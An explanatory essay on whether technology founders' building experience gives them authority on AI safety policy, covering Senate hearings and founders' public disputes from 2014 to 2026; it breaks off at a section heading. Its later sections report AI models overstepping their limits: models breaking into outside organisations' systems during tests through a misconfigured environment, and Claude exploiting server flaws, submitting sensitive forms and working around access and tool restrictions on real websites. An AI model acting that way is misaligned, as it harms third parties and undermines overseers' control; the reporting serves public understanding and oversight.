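# Whether a technology entrepreneur's engineering experience should count as expertise in AI safety policy

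## What does it mean to call a technology founder an expert on AI safety policy?

Founders of technology companies often advise governments on AI safety policy, meaning the public rules and decisions that aim to limit serious harm from AI systems. A founder is someone who started and leads such a company, whether or not they do its engineering. Many founders speak with the authority of builders, people who have helped make a complicated system that works. Legislators and commentators disagree about how much that authority should count in policy. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether builders predict AI's development better than outsiders do, and partly about what "expert" should mean when the subject is a public rule rather than a machine.

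A Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 shows the difficulty of calling a technology founder an expert on AI safety policy. Senator John Kennedy asked three witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed an agency to license AI systems above a certain capability level, mandatory safety tests before a model's release, and audits by outside experts. The US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records that Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people.

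Two years later, at another Senate hearing, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, as Tech Policy Press reported. He told one senator that, having "learned more about how the world works", he was more afraid of policy going too far, according to Tech Brew (2025). When a senator asked whether the industry needed a federal standards institute to support AI standards, three other technology executives said yes and Altman said he did not think so, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). A senator who deferred to Altman's experience at both hearings would have backed licensing in 2023 and opposed something close to it in 2025. Altman had gained more experience of building AI in between, so a listener has to ask what that experience covered and which parts of his advice rested on it.

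### What AI safety policy decides

A bill that Senator Mark Warner brought to the Senate floor in September 2026 illustrates some of the decisions AI safety policy involves. It would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with power to set technical standards, as Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger. Senator Ted Cruz objected, partly because he thought the board would have too much power, and the bill went no further that day. Senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking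 reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Take the 45 days. Whether that is the right number depends on four kinds of question, and they call for different knowledge.

Some AI safety policy questions are about what AI systems do now, such as how long a proper test takes and what it misses. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota. The draft directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Anyone with an account could have run that check, but nobody outside a company can run it on a model the company has not released.

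Some claims about AI safety policy are forecasts. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant his licensing scheme for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, rather than for the models of 2023. He added that he was not sure how long it would take to get there. His main proposal therefore depended on a prediction, which knowledge of how existing models worked could support only indirectly.

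Expertise in AI safety policy also includes judging whether a given rule would work. Altman and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, both told the 2023 hearing that a new agency was needed. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to rely on existing regulators. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators were short of resources and legal powers, and she agreed. They were discussing budgets, statutes and staff rather than how a language model works, and a former regulator may understand those administrative questions better than any engineer. A founder can still help judge a rule, knowing what it would cost the company to comply and where a badly drafted rule would be easy to get round.

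The remaining question is how much risk to accept, and for what benefit. Coons asked Altman how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to deploy. Altman said that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4 after training it, looking for harms and "deciding also what the standards were going to be". Looking for harms is engineering, but setting the standard is a value judgement. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that research done with the model will save ten lives. On average, the release would lead to one death and save ten lives. One person would release the model. Another would refuse, because the possible victims never agreed to the gamble, or because she thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths. They agree on the facts, so nothing either could learn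 by training models would settle their disagreement.

Engineers can still help by estimating what it would take to reduce the risk further. But that is also a factual question, and people who agree on the answer can disagree about whether the reduction is worth it. Altman seemed to accept this in 2023 when he told Coons that policymakers and "the world as a whole" should have the tools to choose the values that models follow.

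Technical judgements often include value judgements. Altman explained to Hirono that OpenAI's models refused all adult content, though the company did not consider such content inherently harmful, because it could not reliably separate the harmless part from the rest. That limitation was a technical finding, but blocking harmless material rather than letting some harmful material through was a choice, and a different company could have chosen otherwise on the same evidence. At the same hearing, Altman said that warfare was very far outside his expertise. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked about drones that select their own targets, Altman answered that "we shouldn't allow that", and then, when Graham pressed him, that it could be done. His work gave him some standing on whether it could be done, but he spoke about whether to allow it as any informed citizen might.

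### Kinds of expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans classified types of expertise for use in public decisions that involve technology. On their account, people become experts by joining a community of practitioners and staying long enough to absorb its tacit knowledge. Collins explains in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016) that this knowledge is gained by practice and cannot be fully put into words. The community does not have to be right, so Collins says a person can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy. A founder whom every other builder recognises as an expert may therefore still share the builders' mistakes.

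The outline *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* lists the kinds of expertise in order, starting with "beer-mat knowledge", named after the trivia on pub coasters. Bread-making provides an everyday example of each kind.

| Kind | What the person has | In bread-making | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | An isolated fact | Knows that yeast makes dough rise | Knows that chatbots predict the next word |
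| Popular understanding | The gist, from journalism and popular books | Has read a book on sourdough | Follows AI in a newspaper |
| Primary source knowledge | The technical literature, read from outside | Has read papers on cereal chemistry | Reads research papers but knows none of the researchers |
| Interactional expertise | Fluency in the field's technical talk, enough for sound judgements, without the ability to do the work | A flour merchant who can tell from a baker's account why a batch failed | A manager who can choose well between research proposals |
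| Contributory expertise | The ability to do the work and add to it | The baker | A researcher who trains or tests models |
| Referred expertise | Experience from one field, applied to judgements in another | A brewer who takes over a bakery | A rocket engineer who assesses AI risk |

Referred expertise is contributory expertise applied in another field, not a higher level of expertise. Its value is disputed. Collins and Evans allow scientists little authority outside their specialisms, while a physicist who reviewed their book in Physics World (*Spot the physicist*) thought that the general lessons of doing science count for a good deal.

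The big jump in the classification comes after primary source knowledge. Collins points out that professionals ignore some published papers, and someone who only reads can't tell which, because those papers look like all the others in the journal. This supports the builders' case against the well-read commentator, but under the same classification people can cross the gap without building anything. Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He built no apparatus and did no calculations, but by the late 1990s he found he could discuss their field with them fluently. To test such fluency, he and his colleagues use an imitation game, in which a real expert questions hidden respondents and tries to pick out the impostor.

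The Physics World reviewer objected that the game excluded mathematical questions, and an experimental gravitational-wave physicist he consulted said mathematics was central to his work. The objection seems fair. The game may show only that an outsider can pass for a physicist on matters where talk is enough. But such matters make up a large share of policy. When Collins sat in on committees that made technical decisions about gravitational-wave research, he saw no calculations or experiments, only people reporting the results of both.

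A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) made a more damaging criticism, that the classification cannot tell a juror or an official which fields are relevant to a decision, or which experts in them to trust. It works best when one specialty plainly covers the problem, but AI safety policy draws on at least machine learning, computer security, safety engineering, law and public administration. Splitting the policy into its four kinds of question partly answers the objection, because a listener can then ask which field is relevant to each. It is not obvious that any field yet has contributory expertise in forecasting AI's long-run course.

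### Which founders, and experts in what

Founders fall into different categories in this classification. A founder who still designs training runs or writes safety tests has contributory expertise, but only in a narrow area. Collins notes that each specialist in a large technical project masters only one or two practices and depends on conversation for everything else.

Most founders of large companies direct technical work and do little of it themselves. Collins considers interactional expertise the main kind that managers of large scientific projects have, because they must choose between technologies in a way that their scientists will respect, generally without making day-to-day technical contributions. This expertise is real, but an outsider can also acquire it, for instance an independent evaluator who has spent years working with the same laboratories. A founder who says "I built this"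 can therefore suggest a larger advantage than the founder has. Founders who direct the work have first-hand experience of running a company, including hiring, raising money and getting a product out on time. That experience helps them judge whether a firm could obey a rule, but it hardly helps them judge whether a model is dangerous.

A founder who mainly supplied the money may have only a popular understanding of the technology but a good sense of which engineers to believe. Collins and Evans call this kind of judgment, which comes from knowing the people involved, "local discrimination", and it could be useful to a legislator. One person can occupy all these positions over a career. Someone who wrote a company's first code may, fifteen years later, mostly read summaries of other people's code.

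### Heard, believed or put in charge

People who say that a founder's experience should "weigh" in policy may mean that legislators should hear the founder as a witness, trust the founder as an adviser, or let the founder decide. Kennedy shifted among all three meanings in about a minute in 2023.

A person needs only a reasonable chance of knowing something useful to be worth hearing, because listeners can discount what they say. Hearing them mostly takes time and a witness seat. At a Senate hearing on AI agents on 30 September 2026, the five witnesses were the heads of two outside evaluation groups, a law professor, a security executive and a forecaster. The chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks,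 so lawmakers were still hearing from the company.

To be believed, a founder has to be in a position to know the truth and willing to say it even when it is inconvenient. Senators differ on when to believe the people who build AI. IAPP reported that Cruz mocked official guidance written "as if AI engineers lack the intelligence" to build responsibly without bureaucrats. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of an "alarmist approach" shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. Two senators are too few to generalize from, but Cruz trusted builders to work without guidance while Moreno distrusted a builder who gave a warning, which suggests that listeners may judge a builder's experience by whether they like the advice.

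No amount of knowledge gives a founder the right to decide for others. A surgeon knows far more than the patient but still needs the patient's consent. On 29 September 2026 the White House released a commitment, signed by President Trump and technology executives, which stated that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Roll Call reported that when Trump was asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he said that they were "outstanding people". On the Senate floor the same day, Senator Brian Schatz set aside whether any individual chief executive deserved trust and asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would restrain themselves if doing so hurt their share price.

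It is consistent to believe what a technology founder says about AI without letting the founder decide policy. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes this position in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026). He argues that Congress should act because the warnings now come from laboratory researchers and chief executives, and that oversight should not depend on what those companies volunteer to do.

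### The two arguments

The argument for builders runs like this:

1. People who build AI systems know things about them that outsiders do not, and some of this knowledge is tacit, so outsiders cannot get it by reading.
2. Experience of building complex systems, including systems other than AI, carries over to judging how AI might fail and which precautions are practical.
3. People who watch the technology develop from inside foresee its course better than people who watch from outside.
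4. Founders' financial interests do not distort what they say so badly as to cancel these advantages.

Therefore a founder's word on AI safety policy deserves more weight than that of an equally able person who has never built anything.

The argument against has premises of its own:

1. Making a system perform is a different skill from finding the ways it can cause harm, and success at one is weak evidence of skill at the other.
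2. Judgement formed in one field often fails in another, and the person who formed it may not notice.
3. Builders' forecasts about AI have not proved more accurate than those of informed outsiders.
4. A founder gains or loses by the rule in question, and might well say the same thing whether or not it were true.
5. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, on which engineering gives no special standing.

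A founder's experience does little to make their views on policy more credible, and legislators should turn to people with less at stake for the technical knowledge that builders have.

Someone can have inside knowledge of an AI company without sharing its interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster at the September 2026 hearing, used to work on forecasting at OpenAI, and said in his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he had resigned partly to speak more freely. But inside knowledge goes out of date after a person leaves, and someone who resigns in protest also has a position to defend.

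The two sides disagree directly about whether expertise carries over between fields, about forecasting, and about financial interest, and evidence on these points can count for or against each side. Their other arguments address different questions. Someone who accepts the whole case against founders' expertise still has a reason to call them as witnesses, because none of its premises rules out that builders know things outsiders don't. The case for builders has four premises, but none concerns who should decide how much risk the public bears. A person could accept all four and still answer Kennedy's question about who should administer the rules by naming someone else, as Altman offered to do.

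## How has the argument over builders' authority gone since 2014?

Elon Musk, who leads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began warning the public about AI in 2014. That August he recommended *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people, and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Metz recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). In October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said if he had to guess at humanity's "biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. He was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, published more of his answer, in which he compared AI developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water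 who is sure he can control the demon he summons.

In November, Musk claimed special authority when he wrote on the website Edge that people had no idea how fast AI was moving unless they had "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind". He added that this was "not a case of crying wolf about something I don't understand". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* records the comment, which later disappeared from the site. Musk had invested in DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, to keep an eye on it, according to Carmichael in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*. Investors talk to researchers and see demonstrations, so he may well have known more about DeepMind's pace than newspaper readers did. But he gave no details, so outsiders could not tell how well he understood what he saw.

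Some people with much more technical training than Musk had already listened to his argument and disagreed. On 19 November 2014, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had Musk to dinner with two of the company's top AI researchers and two other executives. Metz reports that they tried to persuade Musk he was wrong and failed. A few weeks later, Musk called one of the guests, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

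Musk made his best-known claim to authority on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors. "I have exposure to the most cutting edge AI," he told them, and people should be "really concerned about it". He had a stronger basis for this claim than in 2014, because he now co-chaired OpenAI, which he had helped found in 2015, as The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) noted. Again he did not say what he had seen. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, the full transcript, shows that he argued for regulation on other grounds. His companies already answered to car and rocket regulators. This was irksome, he said, but hardly anyone would abolish the aviation regulator and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a quarter when profits were down. He also argued that if a company held back on AI, its competitors would crush it and its shareholders would ask why it was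 not going faster. Only a regulator, he concluded, could make every company slow down together.

Those are business arguments, which a governor could weigh without relying on Musk's word. His exposure to advanced AI supported only the premise that the technology was dangerous, which was the part the governors could not check. News reports based more on that exposure than he did. KQED, for example, reported that what Musk had seen made AI "the scariest problem", but in the transcript he used that phrase after saying that robots would do every job better than people.

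### Who counts as working in AI?

Eight days after Musk spoke to the governors, Zuckerberg took questions in a live video, and a viewer asked about Musk's fears, according to The Next Web (2017). Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". Metz reports that he thought panic so early in AI's development could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that his understanding of the subject was "limited". When another user suggested that Musk win over sceptics by setting out his arguments in a blog post, he answered that a movie was coming soon, as Samuelson reported in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Both founders had AI laboratories behind them,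 but their criticism of each other taught the public almost nothing about AI.

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, replied that month in a TechCrunch interview, which the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) reproduces. He named the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as people who call AI an existential threat. He said that "they don't work in AI themselves", whereas people who do know how hard it is to turn anything into a finished product. He then said Musk was making the same mistake. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* applied the remark to Musk directly and reported that robotics executives from Toyota and Amazon agreed with Brooks.

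Brooks was describing real tacit knowledge. Someone who has spent years getting a robot to cross a carpet has a sense of how far a demonstration is from a product, and in 2017 that was a good reason to doubt that dangerous machines were close. That knowledge is much less useful for judging what would happen if someone eventually built a machine more capable than people. Brooks's test of whether someone "worked in AI" was also hard to apply. Musk co-chaired an AI laboratory and sold cars that partly drove themselves, but he did no AI research, so the answer depended on whether directing and paying for the work counted.

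Another critic, the robotics law specialist Ryan Calo, wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom with "no formal training in the field" (The Irish Times, 2017). Calo is a lawyer, so that standard would disqualify him too. His better argument, in the same passage, was that nothing in the research literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal. That argument doesn't require formal training, because anyone, including Bostrom, can read the literature and report what it contains.

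Brooks discounted Musk for not working in AI, but other critics discounted him because he did. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Carmichael that talk of unleashing a demon was "just irresponsible for somebody who's building self-driving cars". In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker said Musk would stop building those cars if he were serious about the threat, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker* (2018). Musk answered that Pinker did not understand the difference between a car's narrow AI and general AI. The distinction was fair, and Morris agreed with it, but also pointed out that Pinker was not a technologist.

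Hardly anyone in these exchanges separated Musk's standing from his proposal. One researcher who did, quoted in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating, but wanted them to begin with the "stupid AI" already in use, such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons.

### The dispute over what experts believed

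Brooks and Calo both claimed that people inside the field did not share the fear, which Etzioni had tried to show with a survey in 2016. The American AI association sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records in the field, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

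Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was startled to be counted among the unworried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Etzioni could have used his own data for a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

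Dafoe and Russell were right on the central point, that a person can expect a danger to arrive in 40 years and still want to start work on it now, as many people do with climate change. Their own figure also has limits, because "on balance bad" covers outcomes far milder than extinction, but it was enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worried. Etzioni did not defend his inference in his published response. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he and his critics agreed on judging the risk by data.

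Slate Star Codex's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had answered an earlier claim that AI researchers were not worried by listing prominent researchers who had voiced concern. Etzioni still made a version of the claim at a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018. He told the audience that the people who took Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers rather than AI researchers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". Metz, who obtained a recording, also reports that when the philosopher Sam Harris spoke that evening of the danger of a race to build AI, Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, and that researchers should use the calm years to prepare.

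### From "he doesn't understand it" to independent assessment

In May 2020 Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that Musk did not know what he was talking about on AI. The Next Web quotes his later explanation, in which he called artificial general intelligence "a meaningless concept", objected to Musk's claim that it would arrive very quickly, and said that Musk talked about machines taking over instead of the real issues, such as fairness. Pesenti's work gave him good grounds to judge what AI could do in 2020, but weaker grounds for his third complaint, because whether a present unfairness matters more than a possible catastrophe depends partly on values and partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

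In 2023 more than 350 researchers and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as Veiga recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Critics could still object to the warning on other grounds, but they could no longer say that the people who gave it did not work in AI.

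That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, planned a public conversation with Musk. Sunak defended the invitation by telling the BBC that Musk had long been "an investor and developer of AI", according to PoliticsHome. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then led another AI company, told the BBC that Musk was not an AI scientist and called for independent assessment.

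Both descriptions of Musk were accurate, but they matter for different purposes. A prime minister choosing whom to invite may reasonably want someone who pays for AI and decides what to build, while estimating how dangerous a model is requires someone who can examine it. Suleyman's second point mattered more than his first, because Brooks and Pesenti had in effect asked the public to trust better-qualified builders, while Suleyman asked for a judgement from people outside the companies. His argument also applied to himself, since he was a founder. He also admired Musk in other respects. Fortune (2025) reports that he called Musk a "bulldozer" in December 2025 while discussing the heads of rival AI companies.

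### The split of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the danger was less hypothetical. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in August. Veiga notes, as some observers did, that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10%.

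On 12 September Amodei said the industry should slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman and Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, quickly said they agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) and The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes* (2026).

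Amodei was not asking for a complete halt. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) that Amodei thought a pause would cost less than people feared, because companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value existing AI could provide. He compared AI companies with carmakers, and said that when one company has an accident, the others should examine their own records before calling that company unsafe. Hong reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026) that Amodei also proposed international cooperation and independent evaluators to check that frontier companies met common safety standards.

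Altman endorsed the "need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* (2026). Gonzalez's *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he had also called for American regulation and an agreement between the US and China. In 2025, he had opposed mandatory vetting before release.

Jensen Huang took the other side. He is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on. He had called the worries "made up", according to Martindale in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026), and he told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He called the warnings unscientific and irresponsible, and said he suspected ulterior motives.

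Huang gave his reasons on a New York Times podcast on 23 September. He argued that AI is software with an objective that people have given it, so keeping it under control is an engineering problem, which engineers can solve by isolating and testing systems. His main example, according to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese report on the interview, was that Nvidia spends 80% of its research and development on verification, meaning checks that a chip does what its designers intended. He thought that AI laboratories spend roughly 80% on making models more capable and 20% on evaluating their safety, and that they should gradually reverse the proportions.

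Huang also objected to executives who said they needed exemptions from competition and product liability law before they could slow down. Rival companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. He said that a company that has lost control of its product should stop shipping it, and that a laboratory that cannot control its AI must close. Roach's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (2026) reports that he was not against regulation as such and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face. 冷眸's *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026) reports that he favoured cooperation with China on safety but said the 10% estimate of doom had no scientific basis.

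Huang's example from chip-making is the most useful thing any of the five founders said, because it gives a standard that outsiders could check, but it fits poorly with his confidence. If a careful engineering company spends four-fifths of its effort on verification and the AI laboratories spend one-fifth, then by Huang's own standard the laboratories are checking their products far too little before release. Amodei could have used the same figures to argue for a slowdown. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang had come close to that position some weeks earlier, when he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

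Zuckerberg trusted competition to make models better aligned, meaning more faithful to what users want. He wrote on 15 September that laboratories have "a strong natural incentive" to do this because people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask. Meta had delayed its agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait, and he offered this as proof that companies could restrain themselves. He added that Meta was devoting a significant majority of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

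The incentive Zuckerberg described is real when the customer suffers the harm, since an agent that buys the wrong flights will lose its users. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as in July, when the victim was Hugging Face rather than users of OpenAI's models. Lawsuits and bad publicity often reach those cases too when the harm is moderate, but neither helps much after a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

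The quarrel continued to the end of the month. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their warnings to the United Nations in the same week that Huang dismissed such fears as a "distraction", as Ruberry reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (2026). A few days later, the White House commitment of 29 September left each company responsible for its own safety, which was much closer to what Huang and Zuckerberg wanted.

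### The same experience, opposite conclusions

Since 2014, builders have drawn opposite conclusions from the same kinds of experience. Musk said he was afraid because he had seen the most advanced AI, while Brooks said he was calm because he had built AI products. Musk also concluded from running companies that competition forces everyone to hurry, but Zuckerberg concluded from running one that competition makes products safer. Experience building these systems cannot be a sufficient reason for either conclusion if it supports both equally well.

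A rough calculation shows how much the September split should lower a listener's trust in the credential. On the simplified question of whether frontier development should slow down, Amodei, Altman and Musk answered yes, and Huang and Zuckerberg answered no. Assuming each founder judges independently, five founders would split three to two about 8% of the time if their experience leads to the right answer nine times in ten, and about 58% of the time if it does so six times in ten. The split is therefore about seven times as likely if a founder's experience is a weak guide to this question as it is if that experience is a strong one.

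The actual evidence is weaker than seven to one. Reporters look for disagreement, so these five are not a random sample, and founders who follow one another's statements do not judge independently. The question is also only partly factual, because the answer depends on how much risk is worth taking.

Disagreement among builders also doesn't show that they know nothing, or that the truth lies halfway between 0% and 10%, because one camp may be right. A supporter of the builders could point out that Huang sells chips, and that three of the four founders whose companies train frontier models wanted to slow down. The possibility that the people closest to the models have seen something is worth taking seriously, although four people is a small number and Zuckerberg's company had reported an incident of its own. The builders' disagreement doesn't make outsiders more reliable either. The 2026 International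 AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped guide, called the likelihood and timing of losing control of AI "unusually ambiguous", according to Veiga.

### When people question credentials

Most of the people who questioned a builder's credentials also disagreed with the builder's conclusions. Musk said Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was limited after Zuckerberg called warnings like Musk's irresponsible. Pesenti thought Musk was wrong about AI's future and said Musk did not know the subject. Robert Atkinson titled a Fox Business column about Musk's fears *Stick to cars and rockets, Elon*. It is hard to find anyone who questioned Musk's expertise because he was too optimistic about AI.

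The pattern has exceptions. Etzioni said he admired Bostrom's research centre but disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions. Bostrom defended Musk and praised him for funding useful research, but did not claim that Musk knew much about AI. Newspapers are also more likely to report insults than polite agreement, which probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

Pesenti's low opinion of Musk's knowledge rested largely on Pesenti's own view of AI's future, which was the very thing in dispute. A legislator who treated that low opinion as a separate reason to disbelieve Musk would be counting the same view twice. It can be reasonable to think less of someone who reaches a conclusion you are sure is wrong, and most people would doubt the training of a geographer who said the Earth was flat. But a legislator who does not yet know whether AI is dangerous cannot use this reasoning.

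When someone's credentials are beyond question, critics can attack the person's predictions instead, as Huang did with Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's research underlies modern AI, so nobody can say that he does not work in the field. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and said that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, including one that AI would do away with radiologists. The complaint about radiologists is fairer than most of the attacks on Musk, because it concerns a forecast that anyone can compare with what happened.

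In the same interview Huang backed outside auditors for AI companies. Amodei had proposed independent evaluators earlier that month, and Suleyman had asked for independent assessment in 2023. Huang and Amodei disagreed about almost everything else that September, but neither thought the public should have to rely on a company's own account of its safety.

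## What do people who build AI systems know that outside commentators do not?

People who build AI systems see much more than independent assessors, who can assess only what a company lets them see. Builders read the records of what models did in tests, and they use models that the public has never heard of. This access, and what they learn from years of it, is the best argument for listening to them, and a stronger one than the idea that engineers think well about everything. It applies to founders only to the extent that this knowledge reaches them.

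### How tests go wrong

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, partly because of an ordinary configuration error. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the error had left the test environment connected to the open internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, which is normal in such tests. A model that attacked what it took for a practice target could therefore end up inside a real organisation's systems.

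A well-read commentator might have predicted that an AI model would one day attack a real system, but would have found it harder to predict from reading that the model would get in through a wrong setting in a contractor's test. People who run tests every week learn where to look for such mistakes. Much of this knowledge is tacit, because they could not list in advance everything that would make them suspicious. The tests themselves caused the harm here, so someone who had run them would probably want a law requiring more cybersecurity testing to require checks on the test environment as well. A legislator without that experience might assume that more testing could only make models safer.

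In August, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic built an automatic filter that detects when a model probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly gets online. The filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed recent tests of unreleased models and found configuration errors that the models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

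But the builders' intuition did not catch every problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what its model Claude did during a task, from cases where staff thought Claude could have reached the internet. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it used AI agents for the search, and they missed some of the relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found nothing else as serious.

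The company apparently did not know about a break-in by its own model for about seven months, and an outsider's request for data helped reveal it. Outsiders can also develop the practical feel by running tests themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own testing of a Claude model.

### Incidents that only the company can see

Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on, but much of what builders know is simply private. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form when Claude should not have, working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or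 a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

The owner of one of those sites might have noticed an odd request or a strange form, but only Anthropic could see what Claude had been trying to do and that similar things were happening on unrelated sites. Anyone arguing before 9 October about how often models overstep in ordinary use had much less evidence than the company's staff.

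Once Anthropic had published, a legislator could learn about all four patterns without relying on a founder's word, but judging how serious they were still partly depends on trusting the company. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It gave few details because they could expose weaknesses in the sites and because the organisations had asked not to be named. Those are good reasons, but without the details a reader cannot check that the impact was minimal. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, so some officials were better placed than the public to check this.

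### What METR could see inside Anthropic

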